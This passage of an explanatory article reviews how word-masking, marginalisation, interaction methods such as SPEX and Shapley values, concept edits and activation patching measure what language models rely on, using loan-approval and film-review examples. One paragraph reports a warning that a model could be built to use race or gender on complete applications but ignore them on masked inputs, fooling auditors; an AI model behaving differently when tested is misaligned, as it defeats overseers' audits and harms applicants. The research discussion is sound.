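| Placeholder, no correction | 0.161 | 0.189 |
| Deletion instead of placeholder | 0.150 | 0.259 |
| Fine-tuning on masked inputs | 0.170 | 0.152 |
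| Attention masking | 0.027 | 0.140 |
| MCal | 0.001 | 0.009 |

MCal removed over 95 percent of the measured bias on both datasets, while fine-tuning on masked inputs slightly increased it on MedQA. That increase contrasts with the gains from Counterfactual Training, although the two experiments used different models and measured different things. Sridhar and colleagues suspect that MCal did so well partly because it used a separate correction for each fraction. A single correction for all fractions usually did worse than retraining.

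The correction is less useful for a single-word test than these figures suggest. If a decision has two possible answers and the correction only adds constants to the logits of the masked prompt, it changes every word's log-odds score by the same amount. The gap between "income" and "steady" stays the same, even though deleting "income" does more harm to the sentence. W can do more than add a constant, but it also takes only the logits as input, with no information about which word is missing. The correction may also remove some of the content term along with the damage, because it is fitted to restore the original answer even when the missing words were the reason for that answer.

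In a case study with GPT-4o-mini, correction increased the importance of "hematuria" (blood in the urine) in a question about a drug's side effects and reduced that of "suprapubic", which only describes where the pain is. Sridhar and colleagues call the result potentially meaningful but say medical experts still need to check it.

### Substituting other words

A tester can avoid most of the damage by replacing the word with another that keeps the sentence normal. In the earlier example, "Applicant has irregular income and one missed payment" gives a shift of 0.83 nats, but this measures the difference between "steady" and "irregular", not the effect of removing "steady". If the substitute were "regular", the shift might be close to zero. The tester could then conclude that the model treats "steady" and "regular" alike, but not that it ignores how regular the income is.

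Input marginalisation, the weighted average from the earlier loan example, spreads the choice over many substitutes:

p(answer | prompt without word i) = sum over all words w of p(answer | prompt with w in slot i) × p(w | rest of prompt)

*Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization* used BERT, which predicts a missing word from the text on both sides, to estimate the likelihood of each substitute. Replacing the second comma with "not" lowered the probability of "positive" to 0.457, but BERT gave "not" a likelihood of only 0.002 there, so it reduced the average by about 0.001. Running the classifier with each of the 30,522 tokens in BERT's vocabulary would be slow. Skipping those with a likelihood below 0.00001 left 791 on average, and the scores were almost identical.

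Across 500 interpretations, words that human annotators had labelled neutral received an average score of 0.053 with marginalisation and 0.175 with the zero method that had penalised the comma. This difference fits the damage argument, but it is weaker evidence about the model, since a classifier may depend on words that people consider neutral, and a method that hid this dependence would also give those words low scores.

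The researchers deliberately changed the question from how the model would react if a token were absent to how it would react if other tokens replaced it. For example, in a negative review containing "bit" and "disappointing", "bit" counted against the prediction "negative" under marginalisation but not under the zero method. The researchers explain that "bit" softens the criticism compared with a stronger word such as "very". This result depends on "very" being among the likely substitutes.

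The average also includes the original word, so a word that the context makes predictable gets a low score even if the model relies on it. Suppose the rest of a prompt makes "steady" 98 percent likely and "irregular" 2 percent. If P(approve) is 0.80 with "steady" and 0.35 with "irregular", the average is 0.791 and the shift is 0.01 nats, but replacing "steady" with "irregular" would lower the logprob by 0.83 nats. This may be why, for the same classifier, "film" scored 0.256 with the standard BERT and 0.007 after the researchers fine-tuned BERT on film reviews, where the word is easy to predict.

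Marginalisation doesn't guarantee familiar inputs either. In experiments by Hase and colleagues, accuracy was regularly more than 10 points lower with marginalisation than with the best masking method. They replaced at least a fifth of the tokens, and a language model that fills in so much of a sentence may well change its meaning. This should be a smaller problem when only one word is replaced at a time.

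### Training a model to recognise a gap

Another approach is to replace the word with a token that the model has learned to treat as missing information. Madsen, Ismail and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models*, train their model this way from the start. The model, Steerling-8B, is a diffusion language model, which learns by restoring text in which a random share of the tokens has been replaced with a mask token. Most current language models are trained only to predict the next token, not to fill gaps. Madsen and colleagues define a word's influence as how much the answer's logit falls when the mask token replaces that word.

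They require an explanation to satisfy two conditions before they call it faithful:

- Agreement: the scores predict the observed effects of a specified set of edits, to within a stated tolerance.
- Validity: the developers trained the model on those edits, or otherwise prepared it for them.

A measured logprob shift trivially meets the first condition if the edit in question is the same masking that produced it. The damage argument therefore depends on validity, and an ordinary model fails that condition when a tester inserts a token that the model was never trained to treat as a gap. In practice, however, Steerling-8B's scores come from a related method, Integrated Gradients, which moves the word's vector in small steps along a straight line from the mask token to the actual word and adds up the estimated effects on the logit. Madsen and colleagues say that training covers the whole path,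 but most points on the line correspond to no token, so training on masked text directly covers only the two ends.

Replacing a word with a trained mask also measures something different from deleting it. "Applicant has [gap] income" shows that there is a word before "income", and the model has been trained to infer such words from their context. It may treat the gap much as marginalisation does, as an unknown word that is probably "steady". Deletion leaves "Applicant has income", which gives no sign that a word is missing.

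Training on masked text can't make a test of an existing model valid, because the retrained model may use words differently. Developers have to decide in advance that they want this kind of explanation. Madsen and colleagues report that Steerling-8B comes within about 10 percent of the average benchmark performance of similar-sized models trained with 2 to 16 times as much computing power. The loss in performance may therefore be acceptable, but a bank using someone else's model can't choose how it was trained.

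### Whether a response to odd text still counts

Defenders of the experimental view can reply that a model's response to a broken sentence is still its real behaviour. Hase and colleagues largely concede this. Hooker and colleagues had argued that testers can't tell whether a model does worse because information is missing or because the input is unfamiliar. Hase and colleagues answer that, for a single trained model, the cause of the change is clear, because the tester replaced some of the input and the prediction changed. Asking what the model would have done if masked text had been familiar means asking about a different model.

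This reply does not undermine the split into content and damage, because the split compares the same model's answers to a masked prompt and an ordinary one. But the reply is enough for anyone asking about the edit itself. A developer who wants to shorten a prompt needs to know what happens after deleting "and", whatever the reason. So does a bank whose staff type hurried notes with words missing. In both cases the model will receive the damaged prompt, so the answer should include the damage term.

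The shift isn't enough to show whether the model counted "income" as evidence that the applicant can repay, because it combines the effect of losing the word's content with the effect of damaging the prompt. The same doubt applies to the superfluous words that Jiang and colleagues found influential, since deleting those words may have changed the predictions only by breaking the sentences.

Sridhar and colleagues warn that developers can exploit the difference between masked and ordinary inputs to hide a model's use of race or gender. A model could base its decisions on an applicant's race when the application is complete, but ignore race whenever a word is masked. An auditor who masks words would then be measuring real behaviour, but only on prompts that no applicant submits.

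## The view that words act together and cannot be tested one at a time

Masking one word at a time tests each word only while all the others are present, even if the method leaves every sentence intact. Suppose a model approves an application that reads "Applicant has reliable, steady income". If the tester deletes "steady", the sentence still describes the income as reliable, so the model approves the application almost as confidently. The same happens if the tester deletes "reliable" instead. Both words get scores near zero, yet the model might reject the application if both were missing. Critics cite cases like this to argue that words affect an answer in combination, so a list of single-word scores can be accurate for each deletion and still mislead about what the answer depends on.

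### The interaction between two words

Four runs of the model are enough to measure how two words, A and B, act together. Let f be the log-odds of the answer. Then f(AB) is its value with both words in the prompt, f(A) its value with B masked, f(B) its value with A masked, and f(neither) its value with both masked. The rest of the prompt stays the same. Measured in log-odds, the shifts are:

shift(A) = f(AB) − f(B)

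shift(B) = f(AB) − f(A)

joint shift = f(AB) − f(neither)

If each word had the same effect whether or not the other was there, the two single shifts would add up to the joint shift. The interaction, I, is the difference:

I = shift(A) + shift(B) − joint shift = f(AB) − f(A) − f(B) + f(neither)

The joint shift therefore equals shift(A) + shift(B) − I. A tester who has only the two single shifts cannot calculate I or the joint shift, because both depend on f(neither), which takes an extra run to measure.

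The table gives invented values for the loan sentence and for a film review, "Her acting never fails to impress". The answers are "approve" and "positive".

| | A = "reliable", B = "steady" | A = "never", B = "fails" |
|---|---|---|
| f with both words | 3.0 | 2.0 |
| f with A only | 2.9 | −1.0 |
| f with B only | 2.9 | −1.5 |
| f with neither | −1.0 | 0.5 |
| Shift from masking A | 0.1 | 3.5 |
| Shift from masking B | 0.1 | 3.0 |
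| Joint shift | 4.0 | 1.5 |
| Interaction | −3.8 | 5.0 |

In the loan sentence, the probability of approval starts at 0.95. Masking either word alone barely changes it, but masking both lowers it to 0.27. In log-odds, the two single-word shifts add up to 0.2, about a twentieth of the shift from masking both.

The film review has the opposite problem, because its single shifts add up to 6.5 but the joint shift is only 1.5. The example comes from *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025), which notes that methods with one score per word credit both "never" and "fails" with making the review positive. But adding "fails" to a sentence that has neither word lowers the log-odds by 2.0, and adding "never" lowers them by 1.5. Each word raises the log-odds of "positive" only when the other is present. The interaction measures this dependence. "Never" changes the log-odds by +3.5 with "fails" present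 and by −1.5 without it, so the interaction is 5.0.

The size of an interaction also depends on the scale. Suppose two words each raise the log-odds by 3, so that f is −2 with neither word, 1 with either one and 4 with both. The interaction is zero in log-odds, but the same formula applied to the answer's logprobs gives about −1.5 nats, because a logprob can't rise above zero and the second word can therefore raise it only a little. Log-odds are thus the better scale for testing whether two words work together.

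Broken grammar can look like an interaction too. Masking "fails" alone leaves "Her acting never to impress", so part of the 5.0 may come from the broken grammar. Deleting only "and" from "steady income and one missed payment" also makes the phrase ungrammatical, while deleting "and one missed payment" does not. A large interaction among those four words might only show that they belong to the same grammatical unit. The loan sentence with "reliable, steady income" avoids this problem because every version is ordinary English once the tester removes the comma.

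### Causes that have a backup

"Reliable" and "steady" raise a problem that philosophers of causation have long worked on, called overdetermination, in which several causes are each enough for the outcome. *On Preemption and Overdetermination in Formal Theories of Causality* (Dyrkolbotn, 2017) gives an example in which Jane and Julie each give Bob a lethal dose of poison. Either dose alone would have killed him. Under the but-for test, an action is a cause only if the outcome would have been different without it, so neither Jane nor Julie counts as having caused Bob's death.

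Masking one word is a but-for test with a numerical result. Dyrkolbotn finds it hard to see how the but-for test could be wrong when it identifies something as a cause. But the test misses some causes, which is another reason why a shift near zero does little to show that the masked word wasn't a cause.

In the formal version of the test, a factor is a but-for cause if at least one other value it could have taken would have prevented the outcome, so the result depends on which alternatives are available. In another version of the story, Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives him a whole one. If Julie could have given nothing, her dose is a but-for cause, because Jane's half would not have killed him. If the least Julie could have given was half a dose, the two halves would still have killed him, so neither dose is a but-for cause. For the same reason, replacing a word can change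 a model's decision even if deleting it does not.

Halpern's more recent definition of causation handles the simple case by allowing several factors to change at once. It allows a cause to be a set of factors that make the difference together, provided no smaller part of the set does. "Reliable" and "steady" form such a set, since deleting both lowers the log-odds of approval from 3.0 to −1.0 and neither deletion alone makes them negative. Without the requirement that no smaller part suffice, a tester could add any irrelevant word to the set. Dyrkolbotn objects that this requirement excludes too much. If Jane gives Bob half a dose of poison and Julie, who could have given none, gives him a whole dose, Julie makes the difference alone and Jane no longer counts as a cause, although Bob received poison from both.

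A cause can also have a backup that is never used. If Julie had kept her poison in reserve in case Jane lost her nerve, only Jane would have killed Bob. Philosophers call this preemption. A language model might combine "reliable" and "steady", or it might rely on "reliable" and use "steady" only when "reliable" is missing. Either process could produce the four values in the table, so masking both words can show that there is a backup but not whether the model used it. To find out, a researcher would have to look inside the network, where components can also have backups. For such cases, Dyrkolbotn proposes a default called the principle of presumption, which treats a possible cause as preempted only if there is independent evidence that it was. Without such evidence, both words count as having contributed to the approval.

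### What Shapley values average away

Shapley values come from game theory, where they divide the proceeds of a joint effort among the people who took part. To apply them to a prompt, the tester starts with all the words masked and restores them one at a time, noting how much f changes as each word returns. A word's Shapley value is its average change over every possible order. With two words there are only two orders:

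Shapley(A) = ½ [f(A) − f(neither)] + ½ [f(AB) − f(B)]

When both words are masked, restoring "steady" adds 3.9 if it is restored first and 0.1 if it is restored second, so its Shapley value is the average, 2.0. "Reliable" also gets 2.0, and together they account for the whole joint shift of 4.0. This is a clear improvement on masking each word alone, which gives each a score of 0.1.

However, the average doesn't show what kind of combination produced it. Three different pairs of words can all have Shapley values of 2.0:

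| Relation between the words | f with both | f with either one | f with neither | Single shift | Interaction | Shapley value of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | 3.0 | 2.9 | −1.0 | 0.1 | −3.8 | 2.0 |
| Independent | 3.0 | 1.0 | −1.0 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 2.0 |
| Both are needed | 3.0 | −1.0 | −1.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

Someone who wants to change the decision needs to know which row applies. Removing one word turns approval into rejection if both words are needed, but does almost nothing if either is enough.

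Averaging can also cancel opposing effects. "Never" lowers the log-odds by 1.5 if it returns first and raises them by 3.5 if it returns second, so its Shapley value is 1.0. The value for "fails" is 0.5. If f were 1.0 with both words or neither, and −1.0 with only one, both Shapley values would be zero, although masking either word alone would lower the log-odds by 2.0.

The calculation also needs many more runs. A prompt of 8 words has 256 combinations of masked and unmasked words, but a prompt of 100 words has about 10³⁰, so software has to estimate the average from a sample. Many of the sampled prompts are missing most of their words. Accounting for interactions this way therefore makes the problem of damaged prompts worse, since a prompt with half its words masked is much further from ordinary text than a prompt with one word deleted.

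### Searching for interactions in long prompts

A tester can also try to find interactions instead of averaging them away. The formula for two words extends to larger groups. For three words, it requires eight runs. The tester adds the results for all three words and for each single word, then subtracts the results for each pair and for none. The number of words in the group is the order of the interaction. A prompt of 100 words contains 4,950 pairs, 161,700 groups of three and almost 4 million groups of four. Methods that check every group become impractical beyond about 20 words.

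SPEX, the method of Kang and colleagues, avoids checking every group by assuming that only a few interactions matter. It describes the model's output under any mask as a sum of terms, one for each group of words:

f(mask) = sum over all groups of (+1 or −1) × F(group)

The sign is plus if the mask hides an even number of the group's words and minus if it hides an odd number. F(group) is a Fourier coefficient, which is to masks what the strength of one frequency is to a sound. For a two-word prompt, the pair's coefficient is a quarter of I, so it is −0.95 for "reliable" and "steady" and 1.25 for "never" and "fails".

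SPEX finds the large coefficients in three steps. First, it runs the model on a set of masks designed to sort the coefficients into bins and add up those in each bin. If only a few coefficients are large, most bins contain at most one of them. It then repeats the runs with certain words switched between masked and unmasked. This flips the sign of a bin's total depending on which words the large coefficient covers, so the pattern of signs identifies those words. Small coefficients in the same bin add noise, which SPEX corrects for with an error-correcting code from digital communications. Finally, it subtracts the coefficients it has found and searches the bins again. This took 31,488 masks for a prompt of 93 to 215 words, and 43,008 for one of about 1,000 to 2,000 words.

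Kang and colleagues tested the method on three datasets. DistilBERT, a small classifier, rated 160 film reviews. Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct answered 100 HotpotQA questions, which require facts from several Wikipedia articles, and 100 DROP questions, which require counting, adding or sorting facts in a paragraph. The researchers masked words in the reviews and in DROP, and whole sentences in HotpotQA. For the two question sets, they measured how probable Llama's original answer remained after masking.

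The comparison of SPEX with other methods used 10,000 new random masks per input and measured how well each method's scores predicted the model's output. The measure, R², is 1 for perfect prediction and 0 for a method that does no better than always guessing the average output. Banzhaf values resemble Shapley values but give every combination of masked words equal weight.

| Dataset and length | Shapley (SHAP) | Banzhaf | Banzhaf with all pairs | SPEX |
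|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reviews, 8–15 words | 0.62 | 0.84 | 0.96 | 1.00 |
| Reviews, 32–63 words | −0.25 | 0.68 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Reviews, 1,024–2,047 words | −17.31 | 0.59 | too slow | 0.71 |
| DROP, 32–63 words | −0.07 | 0.29 | 0.53 | 0.58 |
| DROP, 256–511 words | −5.29 | 0.44 | too slow | 0.48 |
| HotpotQA, 8–15 sentences | −1.09 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.87 |
| HotpotQA, 32–63 sentences | 0.13 | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.57 |

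Interactions clearly matter on these tasks, but to varying degrees. For short film reviews, one score per word already predicts most of the variation, and adding pairs accounts for nearly all the rest. Interactions matter more on HotpotQA, presumably because the model has to combine facts from several sentences. With 8 to 15 sentences, R² rises from 0.38 with single scores to 0.63 with pairs, 0.77 with groups of three and 0.84 with groups of four. On DROP, even SPEX leaves a third to a half of the variation unexplained.

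The negative figures for Shapley values are weaker evidence against them than they seem, because those values are meant to add up to the output for the full prompt, not to predict the output for a masked one. The test also provides little evidence about single deletions. A random mask hides each word with a probability of one half, so for a 500-word review almost every mask hides between 45 and 55 percent of the words. SPEX may predict the model's output well on such fragments and still be wrong about the effect of deleting one word from the complete review. Kang and colleagues didn't include single-word deletion among the methods they compared.

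### The altered trolley problem

Kang and colleagues also used SPEX to investigate a mistake GPT-4o mini made on an altered trolley problem. In the original problem, a runaway trolley is heading towards five people, and the reader must decide whether to pull a lever that diverts it. In the altered version, the trolley is heading away from the five people, and pulling the lever may strain a muscle because "you haven't yet stretched". The model had to answer true or false to the statement that you should not pull the lever. The correct answer is true, but the model answered "False" 92.1 percent of the time.

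Kang and colleagues masked words of the puzzle and recorded the logprob of "True" minus the logprob of "False". According to the Shapley values, the two occurrences of "trolley" pushed the model most strongly towards the wrong answer. SPEX found a negative fourth-order interaction among "pulling", "lever" and the two occurrences of "trolley". Kang and colleagues note that this combination is typical of the original problem and suggest that the model may be overfitted to it. This explanation is plausible, and more informative than a low score for "trolley" alone. A direct test would be to describe the same situation in other words, for example with a runaway cart and a switch, and see whether the model still answers "False".

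Searching for this interaction by brute force would have been a lot of work, because the altered puzzle has 47 words before the final question, and these make nearly 180,000 groups of four words.

Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct did almost as badly, with 11.8 percent correct over 1,000 attempts, but apparently for different reasons. Under SPEX, many words in its last sentence, about stretching, had negative scores individually, and "you haven't yet" formed a three-word interaction. When the researchers removed that sentence, accuracy rose to 20.8 percent. This is a useful confirmation because removing a whole sentence leaves normal text. The improvement is also surprising because the sentence gives another reason not to pull the lever.

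These models are old. The GPT-4o mini version dates from July 2024, and DistilBERT is older. The trolley result is evidence that single-word scores can hide an interaction, but not that current models make this mistake.

### Fewer runs, and their price

Tens of thousands of runs per prompt are too many for a large model. *ProxySPEX* (Butler, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) reduced the number by using a pattern in the interactions. If a group of words had a large coefficient, the smaller groups formed by leaving out one word usually did too. In 20 film reviews and 20 captioned images, more than 80 percent of these smaller groups also had coefficients among the largest.

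ProxySPEX runs the language model on random masks, then trains a proxy that takes less compute to predict the model's outputs from the masks. The proxy is a set of gradient-boosted trees, which are small decision trees that each correct the errors of those before them. A decision tree splits the data on one word at a time, so it easily learns interactions between words that also have effects of their own. The method then calculates the coefficients from the trees without running the language model again. About 200 coefficients are usually enough.

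For 100 words, SPEX needs about 20,000 runs, and Butler and colleagues report that ProxySPEX reaches the same R² with about a tenth as many. Counting all the computation, ProxySPEX was about three times as fast as SPEX with DistilBERT and five times as fast with a larger model for images and text. They also tested which words, when removed together, changed the output most. Removing the words ProxySPEX chose changed it over 20 percent more than removing those chosen by a method with one score per word. This result is closer to what a tester wants to know than R² is, because it concerns an edit that someone might actually make.

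The trees also rely on a second assumption, that interactions among many words come with interactions among fewer of those words. Butler and colleagues built an artificial function with ten interactions of order five and no smaller ones, and the trees predicted it poorly. The film-review example shows why. If f is 1.0 when "never" and "fails" are both present or both masked, and −1.0 when only one is present, then splitting on "never" alone makes no difference on average, so a tree gains nothing by splitting there first. *ProxySPEX* also warns that if the proxy predicts the language model badly, its interactions may not represent the model's behaviour. *Proxy-Based Approximation of Shapley and Banzhaf Interactions* (2026) removes one source of error by calculating these interactions directly from the trees, whereas ProxySPEX first discards the smallest coefficients and keeps those that make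 up 95 percent of the total squared size.

A list of interactions can also be hard for people to use. *Not All Interpretation Methods Are Created Equal* (Sanchez and Yu, 2026) grades several explanation methods on five levels of evidence. Although Yu helped develop SPEX, he and Sanchez rated it "partial" on three levels and "unaddressed" on two. They argue that researchers struggle to interpret complex combinations of words. They also argue that the human annotations in HotpotQA can't confirm that the model combined the passages in the way SPEX indicates, because the annotations only list relevant text. They add that SPEX hasn't led to a proven way of improving a model's reasoning.

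### Whether a few joint tests are enough

Defenders of single-word testing can accept all of this and reply that interactions between words are few and small. If most groups of words have no joint effect beyond their separate effects, and the exceptions are mainly pairs and triples, a tester could measure the shift from masking each word alone, add a modest number of joint tests, and miss little.

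Some evidence for this view comes from *Cross-LLM Consistency in Inference* (Lou, Yan and colleagues, 2026), which tested newer open models, including Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Phi-4. They picked ten words from each prompt and measured the next token's log-odds under all 1,024 ways of masking them. They then described the results as a sum of AND interactions, which contribute only if all of their words are present, and OR interactions, which contribute if at least one is. "Reliable" and "steady" have an OR interaction of 3.9 and an AND interaction of 0.1, starting from −1.0 with neither word. "Never" and "fails" have an AND interaction of 5.0, on top of −1.5 for "never" alone and −2.0 for "fails" alone.

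Under this description, masking a word removes its own effect and every AND interaction that includes it, but leaves every OR interaction that it shares with another word. The shift for "never" is therefore −1.5 + 5.0 = 3.5, which assigns the whole interaction to "never", and the shift for "fails" counts the same 5.0 again. The shift for "steady" is only its own 0.1, because "reliable" preserves the OR interaction.

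Lou and colleagues report that 50 to 150 interactions typically describe a prompt, although ten words allow roughly 2,000. *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions* (2026) similarly found that the strongest 3 to 5 percent of interactions reproduced the outputs for all masked inputs with very little error. *Reconciling Contradictory Views on the Effectiveness of SFT in LLMs* (2026) checked 20 inputs across several models and datasets and also found a few strong interactions, with a large majority close to zero.

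The evidence that interactions are small is more mixed. When Lou and colleagues compared pairs of models on the same prompt, they found only 2 to 22 interactions that both models shared. These mostly involved few words and were comparatively strong. The 58 to 78 interactions found in only one model more often involved many words. Lou and colleagues regard these as closer to noise because their positive and negative effects largely cancel out. But effects that cancel in the full prompt may not cancel after a word is masked. Suppose one interaction adds 2.0 when words A, B and C are all present, and another subtracts 2.0 when B, C and D are all present. They cancel in the full prompt, but masking A removes only the first and produces a shift of 2.0.

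Some of the apparent sparsity may also come from the methods. Lou and colleagues divide the output between AND and OR interactions so as to keep the number of interactions low. SPEX assumes sparsity, and for the longest film reviews it found an average of only 82 coefficients, with an R² of 0.71. The unexplained variation could come from many weak interactions that SPEX could not find.

Even if strong interactions are rare, the tester has to find them. The eight words of the original loan sentence make only 28 pairs, which are easy to test, but a 100-word prompt makes 4,950, so the tester has to choose among them. Choosing the words with the largest single shifts would miss "reliable" and "steady". The regularity behind ProxySPEX doesn't solve this, because it concerns effects averaged over many masks. The averaged effect of "steady" is 2.0, but its single shift from the full prompt is 0.1.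 The tester would do better to choose words by their meaning and mask together those that give the model the same information.

Lou and colleagues also list three conditions, taken from earlier theoretical work, under which a model's interactions are sure to be sparse:

- Limited order: interactions above a certain number of words have little or no effect.
- Growing evidence: the output rises on average as more words become visible.
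- No sudden collapse: the average output doesn't fall too steeply when fewer words are visible.

"Never fails" violates the condition of growing evidence by itself, since restoring one of the two words takes the log-odds from 0.5 to an average of −1.25. One such pair in a long review hardly affects the average, but some tasks consist almost entirely of such interactions. If a rule makes the answer depend on whether the number of missed payments is odd or even, each missed payment reverses the effect of the others, and the interaction includes all of them. Questions that require several facts at once are more common, and on HotpotQA, a set of such questions, pairs alone did not predict the model well. Lou and colleagues tested only the prediction of a single token, and they did not test large models or the closed models that most people use. It is therefore unclear whether interactions stay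 sparse when a frontier model reasons at length over a long document.

Masking single words and a few pairs fails when the input repeats the same evidence, even if there is only one interaction to find. A loan file might mention the applicant's steady income in the form, a bank statement, an employer's letter, a reference and a covering note. If any one of these mentions is enough for approval, masking four or fewer of them gives a shift near zero. The log-odds fall only when the tester masks all five.

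## The view that an effect on the output does not reveal a mechanism

A tester who masks the right combinations of words and keeps every sentence natural may still not know how the model gets from the prompt to its answer. A logprob shift is a total effect, meaning the change an edit produces in the outcome through all paths inside the model combined. A mechanism is the chain of internal steps that produces the change. Critics who make this argument accept that masking "steady" makes approval less likely, but they object to concluding that the model treated "steady" as evidence that the applicant can repay, because many different processes could produce the same shift.

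Suppose a loan application reads "Ottoline has steady income and one missed payment", and the model gives "approve" a probability of 0.60. When the tester deletes the name, the probability rises to 0.75, so including the name shifts the logprob by −0.22 nats. The model might infer that Ottoline is a woman and approve women less often. It might give a lower probability of approval for any rare name. Or it might respond to the missing subject, since "has steady income and one missed payment" reads like a note in the bank's own files. The table gives P(approve) for each of these processes acting alone.

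| Start of the sentence | Inferred gender | Rarity of the name | Missing subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ottoline | 0.60 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| (name deleted) | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Mary | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Peregrine | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.60 |

A single-word test covers only the first two rows, where the three processes give identical results. Two more runs, with "Mary" and "Peregrine", would distinguish them. Further tests of behaviour can therefore rule out some explanations without looking inside the model. Real cases are more complicated, because a model may combine several processes, and names also differ in the age, class and nationality they suggest.

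### A word and the concept it carries

Deleting the name "Ottoline" doesn't remove the applicant's gender from the prompt if the next sentence calls her "she". The deletion also removes more than a cue to gender. So the effect of deleting a word and the effect of removing a concept are different quantities, and a large effect for a word may have little to do with its meaning.

Oh and Schuler (2023), in *Token-wise Decomposition of Autoregressive Language Model Hidden States for Analyzing Model Predictions*, found evidence of this in small OPT models. They split the model's logits into a contribution from each earlier token plus a remainder, subtracted one token's contribution and recalculated the logprob of the next word. The strongest influence came mainly from collocation, the tendency of certain words to occur together. Grammatical links and references to the same person or thing came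 second. Subtracting a word's contribution leaves the attention weights unchanged, so it can give a different result from deleting the word. But the findings suggest that a word can score highly just because it often appears near the answer.

To measure the effect of a concept, researchers have to change the concept, however many words that takes. Abraham, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues (2022), in *CEBaB*, paid people to do this for 2,299 restaurant reviews. The editors rewrote each review as if the food, service, ambiance or noise had been different and everything else the same. In a simplified example, "Excellent lobster and decor, but rude waiter" becomes "Terrible lobster, excellent decor, but rude waiter". With the originals, this produced 15,089 texts. The concept's effect on a model's prediction for one review is then:

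concept effect = prediction(rewritten review) − prediction(original review)

The edits were often much larger than a single word. Their normalised edit distances clustered around 0.28 and 0.77, on a scale where 0 means no change.

Changing the food from bad to good raised human ratings by 1.84 stars on average and a BERT classifier's predictions by 1.90. Changing the service raised them by 0.98 and 1.42, so service affected the classifier's predictions more than it affected people's ratings. Abraham and colleagues then checked how well existing explanation methods could predict such effects. Most did worse than a simple baseline that found another real review with the desired qualities and compared the classifier's predictions for the two. None of the methods was single-word masking, and the models are now very old. CEBaB matters here mostly because it let researchers measure the effect of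 a concept.

Toker, Calderon and colleagues (2026), in *LIBERTy*, replaced the human editors with an explicit causal model. For a CV-screening dataset, they wrote equations for how attributes such as gender, race, education and work experience depend on each other, and had GPT-4o write personal statements from the resulting values. To change a concept, they set its new value, recalculated everything that depends on it and had GPT-4o rewrite the statement with the same template and author persona. In this causal model, gender affects education and work experience, so changing an applicant's gender can also change the qualifications in the text. An auditor who swaps only the name leaves the qualifications unchanged and so measures a different effect, though either result might be called the effect of gender.

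Toker and colleagues measured sensitivity by adding up the absolute changes in the probabilities of all possible labels. For CVs, GPT-4o scored 0.42 for race, 0.21 for gender and 0.36 for age. DeBERTa-v3, a small model fine-tuned on the generated data, scored 0.72, 0.43 and 0.61. They suspect that GPT-4o's later training made it less sensitive to demographic concepts. That explanation can't be complete, because GPT-4o was the most sensitive to race of the five models in predicting whether a nurse would experience workplace violence.

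Explanation methods did not do especially well on these texts either. The best one ordered two concept effects correctly about 74 percent of the time. Asking a language model to write the changed text, which had worked well on CEBaB, gave the correct order about 49 percent of the time.

Changing a whole concept still measures only the concept's total effect. GPT-4o's effect of 0.21 for gender might come from a direct reference to gender, from the changed work experience, or from both.

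### Following an effect through the model

Mediation analysis divides a total effect according to the route it takes. A mediator is anything on the path from cause to outcome, such as a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer in a language model. The direct effect is the change in the outcome if the cause changes while all the mediators keep their original values. The indirect effect is the change in the outcome if the cause stays the same but the mediators take the values they would have had if it had changed. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Hydra Effect* that information can move between positions in the text only through attention. An earlier word in the prompt therefore has only an indirect effect on the answer.

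Activation patching measures the part that goes through one chosen mediator. Mueller (2024), in *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects*, illustrates it with "The manager", which calls for "is", and "The managers", which calls for "are". With invented numbers, the steps are as follows:

1. Run the model on "The managers" and save the output of one attention head.
2. Run it on "The manager" and record the log-odds of "are" over "is", say −3.0.
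3. Run it on "The manager" again, but replace that head's output with the saved one. Let the rest of the model continue as usual from there.
4. Record the log-odds again. If they are now −1.0, the indirect effect of the edit through this head is 2.0.

A word-level test would compare only the two prompts. If the log-odds are 3.0 for "The managers", the total effect is 6.0. Patching also shows that a third of this effect can pass through this one head. The effects measured for different heads may not add up to 6.0, because one head may feed another, and the same signal is then counted twice.

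Patching shows which component influences the output, but not what information that component carries. The saved output might represent the plural or just the final "s". The tester could repeat the experiment with "The child" and "The children" to see whether the same head carries the difference. For the loan application, the tester could copy a component's output from a prompt about Peregrine into one about Mary. If this raised P(approve), and copying the same component's output in unrelated sentences changed "she" to "he", that would be fairly good evidence that the decision drew on gender. A logprob shift from masking the name could not establish this. But the experiment requires access to the model's activations, which a bank using a closed model through an ordinary API doesn't have.

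### Links that the output doesn't show

Following the literature on causality, Mueller defines a mechanism as a causal chain linking a cause to its effect. He argues that researchers miss parts of the chain if they change one component at a time and look only at the output.

One reason is that each event in a chain can depend on the one before it without the last depending on the first. In an example that Mueller takes from the philosopher Ned Hall, a boulder rolls towards a hiker, who sees it, ducks and survives. The hiker ducked because of the boulder and survived because of ducking, but survival didn't depend on the boulder, since the hiker would have lived without it. In other chains the last event does depend on the first, as when one billiard ball hits a second, which knocks a third into a pocket.

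Suppose A affects B and B affects C. Halpern, whose definition of causation came up earlier, gives two conditions that together guarantee that C depends on A:

- For every value B can take, some value of A would produce it.
- Every causal path from A to C goes through B.

Mueller thinks neurons will rarely meet these conditions. Many other neurons also affect B, and the number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers between A and C. Changing A may therefore affect B strongly but hardly affect the output, even if B matters a lot.

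The same could happen with words. "Missed payment" might lead a model to give more weight to the steady income, so that approval ends up about as likely as if the application had never mentioned the missed payment. Masking "missed" would then barely shift the logprob, even though the word had changed how the model reached its decision.

Mueller's case study concerns Pythia 70M, a very small language model. Marks and colleagues had mapped the circuit, or subnetwork, that it uses to continue numbered lists, for example with "4" after items 1, 2 and 3. They described the circuit in terms of features, which are patterns of activation that people can often label. The circuit combined a mechanism that promotes the next item in a sequence with one that copies earlier parts of the list. But their method had left out the features that produced the main succession feature, in layer 3, so that feature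 seemed to have no cause.

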